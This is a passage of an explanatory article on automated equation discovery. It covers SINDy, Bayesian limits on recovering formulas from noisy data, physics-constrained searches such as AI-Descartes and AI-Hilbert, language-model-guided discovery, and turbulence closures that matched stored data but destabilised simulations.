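| Weak-form SINDy | 25.9% | 0.10 | 0.7% |
| PySR alone | 22.3% | 0.49 | 6.6% |

The last column is much lower because small errors in a differential equation build up when a computer solves it forward in time. Standard SINDy's equations broke down in 98 of the 960 simulations, usually because a value became undefined or grew to more than 100 times its true size, but sometimes because the run exceeded a time limit. Another 381 simulations finished with an R² below zero. A user would notice the breakdowns at once but might not notice the 381 wrong answers. AutoSINDy had 8 breakdowns and 30 finished simulations with an R² below zero. Some other versions of SINDy accept only equations whose solutions stay bounded,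 which prevents runaway values but not wrong terms.

AutoSINDy's lead is large, but the comparison has limits. Its developers tested it on simulated data and started every trial on a given system from the same position. They deliberately gave standard SINDy a broad library, reasoning that a user would not know the form of the law. With a small polynomial library and no noise, standard SINDy passed the 0.99 mark on all six systems. AutoSINDy also benefited from a limit on formula length that suited these short equations. When the researchers relaxed the limit in a smaller check at 5% noise, AutoSINDy's term score fell from 0.81 to 0.70.

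An equation can also count as "recovered" and still be wrong. In one system, the true damping term is ω cos φ, as in the example above, and the training data contain only small swings. AutoSINDy returned ω instead in 118 of 160 runs because its filter keeps the simpler of two terms that look alike. Of those 118 wrong equations, 117 passed the test on a new trajectory. AutoSINDy's recovery rate for that system was 98.1%, but its average term score was 0.51. The wrong equations predict similar swings well enough, but they omit the damping's dependence on φ, and detecting that error would require data with larger swings.

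### The noise level at which the true formula loses

Better libraries and better data would fix the failures described so far. Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and their colleagues showed that above a certain level of noise, even an ideal search through all possible formulas would not always find the true one.

Their approach, Bayesian symbolic regression, assigns each formula a probability of being the one that produced the data. The most probable formula is the one with the shortest description length, which is the amount of information needed to write down the formula and then the data with the formula's help. *Uncovering the limits of model discovery*, a plain-language account of the work, compares this to compressing a file. Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian machine scientist*, approximate the description length as half the Bayesian information criterion minus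 ln p, where p is the formula's probability before anyone looks at the data. Leaving out parts that are the same for every formula, this gives

description length = (N/2) ln s² + ((k + 1)/2) ln N − ln p,

where N is the number of measurements, s² the average squared error and k the number of constants in the formula.

To set p, Guimerà and colleagues collected 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia and counted the operations in each. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, has two multiplications, one division and one square. Formulas with typical numbers of operations get a higher p, and those with no operations, such as "y is constant", get the highest. In one test, their program found the true formula from 400 noisy points, while Eureqa and two other programs did not. The test somewhat favoured their program, because they had drawn the formula at random using the same p.

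Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, used this measure to find where the true formula stops being the best explanation. They compared it with the simplest rival, a constant. The true formula fits better, which shortens the description of the data by

(N/2) ln(1 + δ²/s²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and δ is the standard deviation of the true formula's values over the observed range. The true formula takes longer to write down than the constant, by Δ + ((k − 1)/2) ln N, where Δ is the difference in −ln p between the two. As noise increases, the saving shrinks but this extra length stays the same, so at some point the constant gives the shorter description.

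For 100 measurements and a true formula with two constants, setting δ = 1 and Δ = 10 gives an extra penalty of 12.3. At a noise level of 1, the true formula saves 34.7, well above the penalty, so it is selected. At a noise level of 3, it saves only 5.3 and is rejected. The saving equals the penalty at a noise level of about 1.9, or about 3.9 with 400 measurements.

For large N, the crossing point is approximately

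s = δ √(N / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N)).

Enough data can therefore overcome any finite amount of noise. A wider range of observation also helps if it increases δ. The formula gives an upper limit on the noise, because some other wrong formula may become more probable than the true one at a lower noise level than the constant does. In a simulation with 100 measurements per data set, the true formula was always the most probable at low noise. At a noise level of about 0.6, wrong formulas began to be more probable on some data sets, and above 2 they were more probable on virtually all of them.

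Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that no method can identify the true formula beyond this limit. They argue that the description length ranks formulas by their probability given the data, so no other way of choosing can be right more often on average. This assumes that p fairly describes which formulas occur in nature, and the calculation uses approximations. A program could still return the true formula by luck or because its designers favoured it, but the data would give no reason to prefer it to the constant.

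The limit applies to what the data can show on their own. Outside knowledge that makes the true formula more plausible in advance reduces Δ. In the example with 100 measurements, cutting Δ from 10 to 2 raises the limit from 1.9 to about 3.3. If that knowledge is mistaken, it gives a false formula the same advantage.

### Good predictions from the wrong formula

A program can predict well on both sides of the limit. At low noise, it finds the true formula, and its only errors come from the noise in the readings. At high noise, it chooses a formula that is too simple, but this adds little to the error the noise already causes. In the example with a noise level of 3, the constant's typical error is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, only 5% more than the true formula's. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found the worst predictions, relative to the noise, near the limit.

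These results are for new data from the same range as the old, and they measure how well a formula predicts single noisy readings. When a doctor estimates a drug's average effect on thousands of patients, the noise averages out but the formula's own error remains. In the example, that error is as large as the entire effect the true formula describes.

Most programs do not fall back on a constant when the data are poor. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) generated readings of the number 31 plus noise and gave them to PySR at its default settings. PySR returned a false relationship for all 12 combinations of noise level and number of readings. By default, it selects the formula at which the error drops most sharply for each added bit of complexity. This rule can never select a constant, because there is no simpler formula to compare it with. The Bayesian program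 correctly returned a constant in all 12 cases. The Bayesian program's developers ran the comparison, but the flaw they identified follows from PySR's selection rule. Schaffer's E* had avoided this problem in 1990 because it could report "no relationship identified".

Near the noise limit, many formulas can explain the data about equally well, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo consider this normal for real measurements. Guimerà and colleagues had already found an example in data on friction in rough pipes, which the engineer Johann Nikuradse measured in the 1930s. Their program sampled more than 18,000 formulas, and none was clearly more probable than the rest. Many gave the wrong behaviour for flows much faster than any Nikuradse had measured. The formula closest to the median prediction of the whole set agreed with theory there. If a program reports only its best formula, the user cannot see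 that other likely formulas give different predictions.

### A network that predicted orbits without the law of gravity

Large neural networks raise the same question, since they can predict very accurately without producing a formula. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in systems outside its training data with an R² above 0.9999.

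Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained it further on a small number of true gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. This should have been easy if its orbit predictions relied on something like Newton's law, but its force predictions were poor. They next trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used PySR to find a formula that linked its predictions to the two masses and the distance r. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems.

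| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the five formulas contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered the correct law from that model's predictions in every sample, so neither PySR nor the choice of samples caused the failure. The exact form of the five formulas probably means little, because PySR tends to return elaborate formulas when there is no simple relationship to find. The stronger evidence of failure is that the force predictions were poor and followed no single law across the samples.

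Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random code at the start of training. Even after training, the codes reflected the true positions only roughly, and without accurate positions a network cannot calculate the distance that gravity depends on.

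Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates from simpler simulations, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They then checked which quantities they could read off from the networks' internal values, and found that this depended on how many past positions a network received. With 100 positions, they could read off the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read off the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The networks given 100 positions resemble Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and those given two resemble Newton's explanation of orbits by a force.

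The networks with more past positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so a researcher choosing by prediction error would have picked one that fitted ellipses over the one that encoded the force. Liu and colleagues used two positions because they already knew that the next position can be calculated from just the current and previous ones using Newton's equations. They also had to know about force before they could look for it inside the network. As with Schmidt and Lipson's program, the people who designed the search supplied some of the physics.

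## From 2018: Building known physics into the search

Developers can also supply physics explicitly, as rules that every candidate formula should satisfy. These rules remove formulas that fit the data but contradict known physics. They range in strength from a check on units, which excludes relatively few formulas, to a proof that the formula follows from established theory, which excludes almost all of them. Stronger rules need more knowledge from the user and do more damage if that knowledge is wrong.

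### Unit checks

A formula for a distance cannot add metres to seconds. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) used this fact to shrink the problem before the search begins. The program lists the units of each variable and looks for combinations in which the units cancel.

For the falling body, the variables are the distance s in metres, the time t in seconds and the acceleration g in metres per second squared. The only product of powers of g and t with units of metres is gt². The law must therefore be s = Cgt², where C is a pure number, which rules out a straight line in t. Only the value of C, which is ½, has to be found from the data.

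Most problems still have some variables left after unit analysis. For example, the gravitational force between two bodies depends on nine quantities: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. Unit analysis reduces these to six ratios without units. The program then trains a neural network on the data and uses it to look for further simplifications. It found two pairs of variables in which only the difference between the two mattered, which left four variables. It also found that the formula was a product of two separate parts and solved each part by fitting polynomials.

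AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a test set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while Eureqa recovered 71. On a harder set, it raised the best success rate from 15% to 90%. The first set had up to 100,000 noise-free data points per equation. With ten slightly noisy points per law, AI Feynman recovered only 40 of 81 laws, according to Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023) in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*. The unit step can be used without the rest of the program. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression and Universal Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Dimensional Analysis* (2024) reports that this step improves symbolic regression and works with any algorithm.

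A unit check accepts any function of a ratio that has no units. If the falling body starts with speed v, the true law is s = gt² × (½ + v/(gt)), but s = gt² × cos(v/(gt)) also passes because v/(gt) has no units. The check is also useless if constants can have any units. The false line s = 10.79t − 5.886 passes if 10.79 is in metres per second and 5.886 is in metres.

### Linear constraints and energy

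SINDy also lets users set linear constraints on the coefficients of its equations, written as Cξ = d. Here ξ is the list of all coefficients, and each row of C, with its entry in d, gives one constraint. For example, to make the third and seventh coefficients add up to zero, the row has a 1 in those two positions and zeros elsewhere, and its entry in d is 0. Loiseau and Brunton introduced this version in 2018 for fluid flows.

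In many flows, the nonlinear terms move energy between different motions of the fluid without creating or destroying any. Kaptanoglu, Callaham and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting global stability in data-driven models of quadratic nonlinear dynamics*, impose this as a constraint. One of their test cases is the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = 28x − y − xz

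dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

If the energy is ½(x² + y² + z²), it changes at the rate x·dx/dt + y·dy/dt + z·dz/dt. The two nonlinear terms contribute y(−xz) + z(xy), which is zero. If noise leads SINDy to estimate their coefficients as −0.98 and 1.03 instead of −1 and 1, they contribute 0.05xyz, so these terms wrongly add energy whenever xyz is positive. The energy-preserving condition forces such terms to cancel exactly. For three variables and all terms up to quadratic ones, it consists of ten equations and reduces the number of free coefficients from 30 to 20.

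The condition does not restrict the linear terms, so dx/dt = 0.1x satisfies it even though x grows forever. Kaptanoglu and colleagues compared the methods on noisy Lorenz data. Most of the ordinary SINDy models diverged. The constrained models mostly stayed bounded, but many settled at a fixed point, whereas the real system keeps moving chaotically.

### The trapping theorem

To rule out runaway models, Kaptanoglu and colleagues used Schlegel and Noack's 2015 theorem for equations with energy-preserving quadratic terms. The test is whether energy, measured from a well-chosen centre, falls everywhere far from that centre.

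For the Lorenz system, a suitable centre is x = 0, y = 0, z = 38. With w = z − 38, the energy measured from there changes at the rate

−10x² − y² − (8/3)w² − 101.3w.

The squared terms remove energy, and the last term can add it. Because the squared terms grow faster with distance from the centre, they always remove more energy than the last term adds beyond a distance of about 101. Every trajectory that starts outside the sphere of this radius moves inward, and none that starts inside can leave. The theorem states that, apart from some special cases, such a trapping region exists exactly when some choice of centre makes the squared part negative in every direction.

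Trapping SINDy searches for the model's coefficients and the centre of a trapping region together. It enforces the energy-preserving condition exactly, but it favours models with a trapping region without requiring one, because that requirement tends to ruin the fit. The user therefore has to check afterwards whether the chosen model has a trapping region.

On the noisy Lorenz data, trapping SINDy's models stayed bounded and reproduced the system's long-run motion. The researchers also modelled the swirling wake behind a cylinder. Their five-variable model was provably bounded. Their nine-variable model narrowly missed that guarantee, but it stayed bounded from all of the many random starting points they tried. None of their eight-variable models, which lacked a variable for changes in the average flow, was stable from every starting point.

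The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. The trapping region for the Lorenz model had a radius about 4 times that of the training data, and for two other systems the ratios were 218 and 597. The theorem does not cover equations with cubic terms or sines, which excludes the Duffing oscillator and the pendulum. The search also becomes slower and harder with more variables.

### AI-Descartes: fit first, then try to prove

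A user can also supply a whole theory, not just single facts about units or energy. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) combined symbolic regression with an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. The user writes the background theory as axioms. Symbolic regression proposes formulas from the data, and the prover tries to derive each one from the axioms. If the prover fails, the system calculates how far the formula's values are from those the axioms imply.

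For Kepler's third law, the axioms included Newton's law of gravitation and the balance of forces in an orbit. The data covered the solar system, planets of other stars, and binary stars, which are pairs of stars that orbit each other. The prover could not derive any of the candidates. For the binary stars, the three candidates compared as follows, where p is the period, d the distance, and m₁ and m₂ the masses.

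| Candidate for p | Largest error on the data | Largest gap from the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A long formula with many powers of d, m₁ and m₂ | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| (√(d³) + m₁³m₂/√d) / √(m₁ + m₂) | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| √(d³ / (0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 0.08% |

The exact law in these units is √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)). The last candidate is almost identical to it but fits the data worst, so a search guided by error alone would have chosen the long formula. Even the last candidate cannot be strictly proved, because it has 0.9967 where the exact law has 1.

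The system can also test extrapolation without new measurements. It widens the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten and checks whether the gap between the formula and the theory grows. The best formula for the solar system, p = √(0.1319d³), failed this test for the masses, which it leaves out. Leaving them out doesn't matter for the planets, because the sun is far heavier than any of them, but it would matter for two stars of similar mass.

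In another test, the system did not recover Einstein's formula for the slowing of moving clocks. Its best candidate was a simple multiple of v², where v is the clock's speed. A check against the axioms showed that this formula stays within 2% of the true effect up to 100 million metres per second, a third of the speed of light. At the speed of light, it gives about half the true effect.

The only proofs were of formulas from chemistry that relate the amount of gas stuck to a surface to the pressure. For methane on mica, the prover derived Langmuir's formula, which was off by at most 13% on the data. For isobutane on silicalite, it derived the same form, but the error reached 51%. Langmuir's axioms assume that all the sites where gas can stick are alike. A candidate with the form of a two-site formula was off by at most 10%, but the prover ran out of time on it. A proof verifies that a formula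 follows from the axioms, but it does not validate the formula, because the axioms may not suit the material, and here they probably did not.

Cornelio and colleagues assume that the axioms are correct and complete. They also note that few scientific theories exist in a form a prover can read, and that the prover's running time is unpredictable.

### AI-Hilbert: data and theory in one search

AI-Descartes can reject a wrong formula but cannot use the theory to find a better one. Cory-Wright and colleagues built AI-Hilbert to do this. It looks for the formula with the lowest value of

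total error on the data + weight × distance from the theory.

Both the axioms and the answer must be polynomial equations or inequalities. The speed v needed to escape a planet of mass M and radius r shows how a derivation works. For an object of mass m with kinetic energy K and gravitational energy U, the axioms reduce to

K − ½mv² = 0, Ur + GMm = 0 and K + U = 0.

Multiplying these by 2r, 2 and −2r and adding the results cancels K and U, which leaves 2GMm − mv²r = 0, or v = √(2GM/r). AI-Hilbert searches for multipliers of this kind, which serve as a proof that anyone can check by multiplying out.

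With a complete set of axioms, AI-Hilbert needs no data to derive a law. To see how data can replace missing axioms, Cory-Wright and colleagues removed axioms behind Kepler's third law and supplied noise-free simulated measurements. AI-Hilbert needed 46 data points to recover the law with one axiom missing, and 71 with all of them missing. With fewer points, it returned wrong formulas that fit the training data almost perfectly.

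In a comparison on 17 problems, AI-Hilbert recovered every law, PySR recovered ten and AI Feynman seven. The comparison was unequal because the other programs worked from data alone, usually ten noisy readings, while AI-Hilbert had axioms from which the answer follows. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well AI-Hilbert would do on an undiscovered law.

The method also needs a lot of computing time and memory. Deriving the power of gravitational waves from two orbiting bodies took four hours on a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory, and nearly all of that time went into setting up the problem. Theories that involve derivatives or integrals need work by hand first. For flow through a pipe, the researchers themselves assumed that the speed was a quadratic function of the distance from the centre.

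Both groups tested what happens when an axiom is wrong. Cornelio and colleagues replaced the constant speed of light with a Newtonian rule under which moving clocks do not slow down. Every formula their system had found from real clock data then disagreed with the theory by more than the set tolerance, even at the measured speeds, which showed that the new axioms did not fit the data.

Given the Newtonian rule alongside the correct axioms and the same clock data, AI-Hilbert discarded the false rule and returned Einstein's formula. It also recovered Kepler's law from four binary-star observations after the researchers added a false axiom that ignored the smaller body's mass. In both tests, the list included all the correct axioms, and the researchers limited the program to at most five of the six axioms listed. In the clock test, they also required it to drop one of the two conflicting axioms.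 Without some limit, every formula would appear consistent with the theory, because contradictory axioms can prove anything.

### Language models as a source of prior knowledge

Writing axioms takes an expert. A language model trained on the scientific literature can suggest useful variables and likely forms without one. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, compared several ways of using these suggestions:

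- The model writes the formulas, and numerical fitting supplies the constants.
- PySR generates the formulas, and the model decides which to keep.
- The model chooses the variables, operators and search depth, PySR searches within those limits, and fixed numerical criteria decide which formulas survive.

The last arrangement did best overall on 74 Feynman equations and seven harder problems. It also used about 4% as much language-model text as a leading system that relies mainly on the model. When the model wrote the formulas, accuracy was nearly perfect on standard forms but fell sharply on unusual ones, such as an altered law of bacterial growth. When the model chose among PySR's formulas, it did poorly even on one of the oscillators, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its insensitivity to small differences in error. Their main test still consists of textbook equations, so recall may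 also have helped the model choose variables and operators.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, found signs of such recall. On Feynman problems, a language model's error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests that it had remembered the answer rather than improved it step by step. *LLM-SRBench* contains 239 problems designed to make recall harder. Of these, 111 use a textbook equation solved for a different variable, so the required formula looks less familiar. The other 128 combine known terms with invented ones. For example, a chemical reaction rate might include the standard term −kA, where A is a concentration, and the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

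The best systems found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations and 28.1% of the partly invented ones. They used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the scores are not a good measure of current ability. Without seeing any data, GPT-4o-mini found 7% of the rearranged equations but almost none of the partly invented ones, so rearranging an equation reduces recall without eliminating it. *A-SR*, which uses the benchmark, explains that a rearranged equation can keep recognizable parts and that the problem description can give hints.

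*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) generates hidden systems from private random seeds, so the answers cannot be in any AI model's training data. An AI agent reads a short description, runs simulated experiments within a set limit and proposes equations, and a separate program fits the constants. The agent may have to work out that unmeasured quantities exist. The final model must predict the results of experiments outside the normal range, under new interventions and over longer times. For systems without randomness, it passes if its error stays below a tenth of the system's variation.

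| Solved | Systems that change over time (48) | Static and causal systems (16) | Random systems (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 22 | 9 | 7 |
| Nine older methods combined, including SINDy and PySR | 4 | 10 | Not tested |

Seven other language models solved between 17 and 24 of the 80 systems. The agents cannot have succeeded by remembering the equations, although knowledge of common mechanisms may still have helped. They usually solved a system without finding its true equations. Of the 230 final models that passed, 224 had different terms from the hidden system, and 25 had the wrong number of unmeasured quantities.

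Most failures came from choosing the wrong equations rather than from poor data. In 268 of 490 failed investigations, the true equations passed once their constants were fitted to the experiments the agent had run. Agents also tended to trust the training error. One revision by DeepSeek v4.1 Flash cut the training error by 76% but raised the test error from 0.29 to 126. In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, the final model predicted less accurately than an earlier one, although this rarely turned a pass into a failure.

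### Could a constraint block a real surprise?

All these safeguards favour what people already believe. A program with only Newtonian axioms would have counted the correct formula for moving clocks as an error. Even a unit check could have hidden the effect. If the user lists only the clock's speed and its frequencies at rest and in motion, no ratio without units can include the speed, so a program restricted to constants without units would produce a formula in which speed makes no difference. Adding the speed of light to the list solves the problem, but someone must first suspect that it matters.

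The danger depends on whether a constraint discourages a formula or forbids it. In the noise-limit calculation by Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues, enough data can overcome a formula's low starting probability. No amount of data can recover a formula that the search forbids. Exact rules such as Cξ = d can therefore exclude a correct formula, as can a narrow candidate library. AI-Descartes is safer in this respect because it reports the error on the data and the distance from the theory separately, so a user can see when they conflict. The isobutane result was such a conflict, and it pointed to an assumption that deserved checking.

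Ji and colleagues provide limited evidence on whether wrong prior knowledge does harm. They had agents study two systems in turn that shared a mechanism. Agents that started the second study with a correct model of the first system solved it in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. Agents that started with their own failed model solved 1 of 29, and agents that started with no model solved 2 of 29 in the same studies. Correct knowledge clearly helped, but the numbers are too small to show whether wrong knowledge hurt.

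None of these tests included an unexpected law, because the researchers knew every law in advance or had generated it themselves. The objection is sound in principle, but nobody has measured how often it matters. Well-tested laws such as energy conservation are still far more likely to be right than a conflicting formula fitted to a few noisy readings. A sensible precaution is to run the search with and without the constraint and compare the results on measurements from a new range. If the unconstrained formula predicts clearly better there, that is a reason to re-examine the constraint as well as the data.

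## 2020–2025: A turbulence formula that matched the data and destabilised simulations

Building physics into a search helps only if the developers choose the right physical constraints. In 2020, two researchers searched for a formula for ocean turbulence and required every candidate to conserve momentum. Their formula did well on held-out data, but an ocean simulation became unstable when they added it. By 2025, other researchers had traced the likely fault to how the formula handled energy and found a version that could run in a simulation.

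### Why simulations need closures

A flow simulation divides space into cells and stores an average velocity for each. This leaves out swirls smaller than a cell, even though they push on the larger flow. Resolving every swirl in an ocean current or atmospheric jet would require calculating 10²² to 10²⁷ values at each time step, according to *Data-driven modeling of multiscale phenomena with applications to fluid turbulence* (Choi, Ugliotti and colleagues, 2025). Typical climate models use cells 25 to 100 km wide, and many ocean eddies are no larger than that.

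The equations of fluid motion multiply velocities together, and the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. Suppose the velocity rises steadily from 1 to 3 metres per second across a cell. The average is 2, and its square is 4, but the average of the squared velocity is 4.33. The simulation stores only the 2, so a closure has to supply the missing 0.33. For a two-dimensional flow with velocities u and v, there are three such missing quantities, which make up the subgrid stress τ:

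τ_xx = avg(u²) − avg(u)²

τ_xy = avg(uv) − avg(u) avg(v)

τ_yy = avg(v²) − avg(v)²

Most closures used in practice treat the small swirls as extra friction. They predict the stress poorly and often remove too much energy, but simulations that use them are usually stable.

An offline test of a closure uses stored data and takes less computation than an online test. Researchers run a fine simulation once, average its output over larger cells, feed the averaged velocities to the closure and compare its predicted stress with the true stress. In an online test, they run a coarse simulation that uses the closure. The closure's output then changes the velocities it receives at the next step, so errors can build up. An error that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. An offline test cannot detect this growth because every input comes from the fine simulation.

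### An ocean formula at half strength

In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures*, Zanna and Bolton (2020) simulated an idealised square ocean, 3,840 km wide, at a resolution of 3.75 km. They averaged the output over 30-km cells and took 1,000 snapshots, using half to search for equations and half for testing. They used a form of sparse regression that drops any term whose coefficient is too uncertain.

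The simplest formula had one term for each direction and explained about 20% of the variation in the eddies' push on the larger flow. A formula with three terms explained just over half, and one with nine explained up to 80%. Zanna and Bolton chose three terms to keep the formula simple. On the held-out snapshots, it reproduced the average push and its variability much better than a closure that Anstey and Zanna developed from theory in 2017.

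They then put the formula into a different, simpler ocean model with 30-km cells, and the simulation became numerically unstable. To keep it running, they multiplied the formula's output by 0.5, a value they found by trial and error. At half strength, the formula raised the flow's kinetic energy about halfway from the coarse model's level to the fine model's. A neural network trained on the same data came within about 5% of the fine model's energy. It also needed adjustment, because at full strength it produced currents of around 10 metres per second.

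The 2017 closure was also unstable at full strength, so the automated search was not the root cause of the instability. Zanna and Bolton thought that adding more terms, random variation or dependence on past flow might help, but they did not identify the cause.

### The same formula in every flow

To find out, Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, repeated the search on simpler flows. They simulated three cases of two-dimensional turbulence and three of convection, in which fluid circulates between a warm floor and a cool ceiling. Their candidate libraries had 546 terms for the stress and 614 for the heat flow. They also varied the cell size and the filter (the method of averaging).

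With three of the four filters, the search kept returning the same kind of formula. For two-dimensional turbulence, it was

τ_xx = (Δ²/12) [(∂u/∂x)² + (∂u/∂y)²]

τ_xy = (Δ²/12) [(∂u/∂x)(∂v/∂x) + (∂u/∂y)(∂v/∂y)]

τ_yy = (Δ²/12) [(∂v/∂x)² + (∂v/∂y)²]

where Δ is the width of the filter. The fitted value in place of 12 was typically between 11 and 12, and it did not depend on the fluid or on how turbulent the flow was. One filter, which averaged the data twice, gave about 6 instead. The predicted stress had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true stress in two-dimensional turbulence. Correlations in convection were often above 0.9 but sometimes nearer 0.8.

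The formula dates from the 1970s, and engineers call it the nonlinear gradient model. It is the first term of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth curve by a straight line and then adds corrections for its curvature. In the example above, the velocity changes by 2 metres per second across the cell, so the formula gives 2²/12 = 0.33, exactly the missing amount. The same calculation works for temperature or any other quantity that changes steadily across a cell. The search had therefore found a fact about averaging, which is why it produced the same formula for such different flows.

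The result also depends on how researchers define the true stress. Averaging twice roughly doubled that stress in the stored data. The fourth filter, which removes all features below a certain size, gave a very different stress. The Taylor expansion does not exist for that filter, and the search found no reliable formula.

When Jakhar and colleagues put the gradient formula into running simulations, all six cases failed at every resolution they tried. Fine ripples appeared and grew until the simulations blew up.

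### Why an accurate stress can transfer no energy

In real turbulence, energy passes between large and small swirls in both directions. The rate at which it leaves the resolved flow depends on the stress and on how the velocity varies from place to place. Write a for ∂u/∂x, b for ∂u/∂y and c for ∂v/∂x. If the fluid cannot be compressed, ∂v/∂y must equal −a, and the rate is

P = −a(τ_xx − τ_yy) − (b + c)τ_xy.

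The gradient formula gives τ_xx − τ_yy = (Δ²/12)(b² − c²) and τ_xy = (Δ²/12)a(c − b). Substituting these gives

P = −(Δ²/12) [a(b² − c²) + a(c² − b²)] = 0.

The two parts cancel at every point and moment in any flow. For example, with a = 1, b = 3 and c = 2, they are 5 and −5. The formula neither removes energy from the resolved flow nor adds any to it.

A formula can match the stress closely and still have this fault, because the largest part of the stress cancels out of the energy calculation. All the energy transfer comes from the small remainder that the formula leaves out. Choi and colleagues later measured this in nine simulations, using a score where 100% is a perfect prediction. The gradient formula scored between 88% and 99.9% on the stress and 0% on the energy transfer in all nine.

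Nothing in the selection criterion directed the search towards the remainder. The search chose terms by their squared error on the stress, and the user then picked the point where adding terms improved the fit little. Jakhar and colleagues also tried small libraries based on turbulence theory and got essentially the same formula. Testing on held-out data could not reveal the fault either, because the test used the same measure of success as the search.

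They called the missing energy transfer the likely cause of the instability in two-dimensional turbulence. The algebra proves that the transfer is zero, but not that this makes a simulation blow up. In convection, where they had averaged the data in only one direction, the transfer of kinetic energy was not zero and the formula often predicted it well. There they suspected that the instability arose because the formula poorly predicted the return of potential energy from small swirls to the larger flow. The error measure may not be the only cause, because a neural network trained with a similar measure in 2022 had produced stable simulations.

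Researchers had already found in the 1990s that the gradient formula was unstable, mainly in three-dimensional turbulence, and work from 2003 onwards had shown that it transfers no energy in two dimensions. Zanna and Bolton had noted that their formula was related to the gradient model, but they cited the model's promise in other flows. A closer look at the earlier research would have given warning of problems that could not be detected in the stored data.

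### The missing term

Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, still fitted coefficients to the stress, but they now chose among the formulas by energy transfer as well. They measured the total transfer, the energy passing to small swirls and the energy coming back. They also enlarged the library to 930 terms, including some that depended on how the flow had been changing.

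In four kinds of two-dimensional turbulence, the search now returned the gradient formula plus one further term. For τ_xx, this term is

(Δ⁴/288) [(∂²u/∂x²)² + 2(∂²u/∂x∂y)² + (∂²u/∂y²)²].

The new term is the next one in the Taylor expansion. The original formula assumes the velocity varies linearly across the filter, and the new term accounts for its curvature. None of the chosen formulas included the terms for memory.

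The correlation with the true stress rose only slightly, to above 0.99, but the energy transfer went from zero to about 62% of its true average. Choi and colleagues found the same contrast in their own simulations. The table gives their scores for the three flows with the lowest viscosity.

| Flow | Stress, old formula | Stress, with new term | Energy transfer, old formula | Energy transfer, with new term |
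|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small swirls | 88.4% | 95.4% | 0% | 72.3% |
| Freely decaying | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 83.1% |
| Large swirls | 99.93% | 99.99% | 0% | 94.0% |

In the last row, the stress score rises by 0.06 percentage points while the energy score rises by 94 points. Anyone who looked only at the stress score would have dropped the new term as unnecessary.

With the new term, simulations stayed stable over long runs if the grid was fine enough. They also reproduced how often extremely strong swirls occur, which the friction-like closures did not. Without the new term, simulations were unstable at every resolution. Adding a third Taylor term raised the energy transfer to about 78% of the true average on stored data but made little difference in running simulations.

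Resolution remains a limit, because the simulations were stable only when the grid captured more than 80% of the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid spins. Small swirls hold a larger share of the enstrophy than of the energy, so this requires a finer grid than capturing 80% of the energy would. Jakhar and colleagues compare the requirement to a common rule that three-dimensional simulations should capture at least 80% of the kinetic energy. It is still a serious restriction, because closures are most needed on coarse grids. The search had chosen the same formula at every grid size, so this limit was not apparent from the stored data. The 2025 study also did not test the formula for convection.

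### Other repairs

A separate team, Ugliotti, Choi and colleagues (2026), reached the same two terms in *Physics-informed data-driven inference of an interpretable equivariant LES model*, using a different search method and their own simulations. They found that the two-term formula could still underestimate the average energy transfer by as much as 50%. Unlike the 2025 study, they found no reliable third term based on the resolved flow alone. They instead added a new quantity for the unresolved swirls and an equation for how it changes over time.

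This larger model was more accurate when run in simulations, but the researchers also had to adjust it by hand. They added damping terms because energy built up in the smallest resolved swirls, and they replaced part of the new equation to stop its solutions from fading away or growing without limit. They did not examine how sensitive the results were to the details of the damping.

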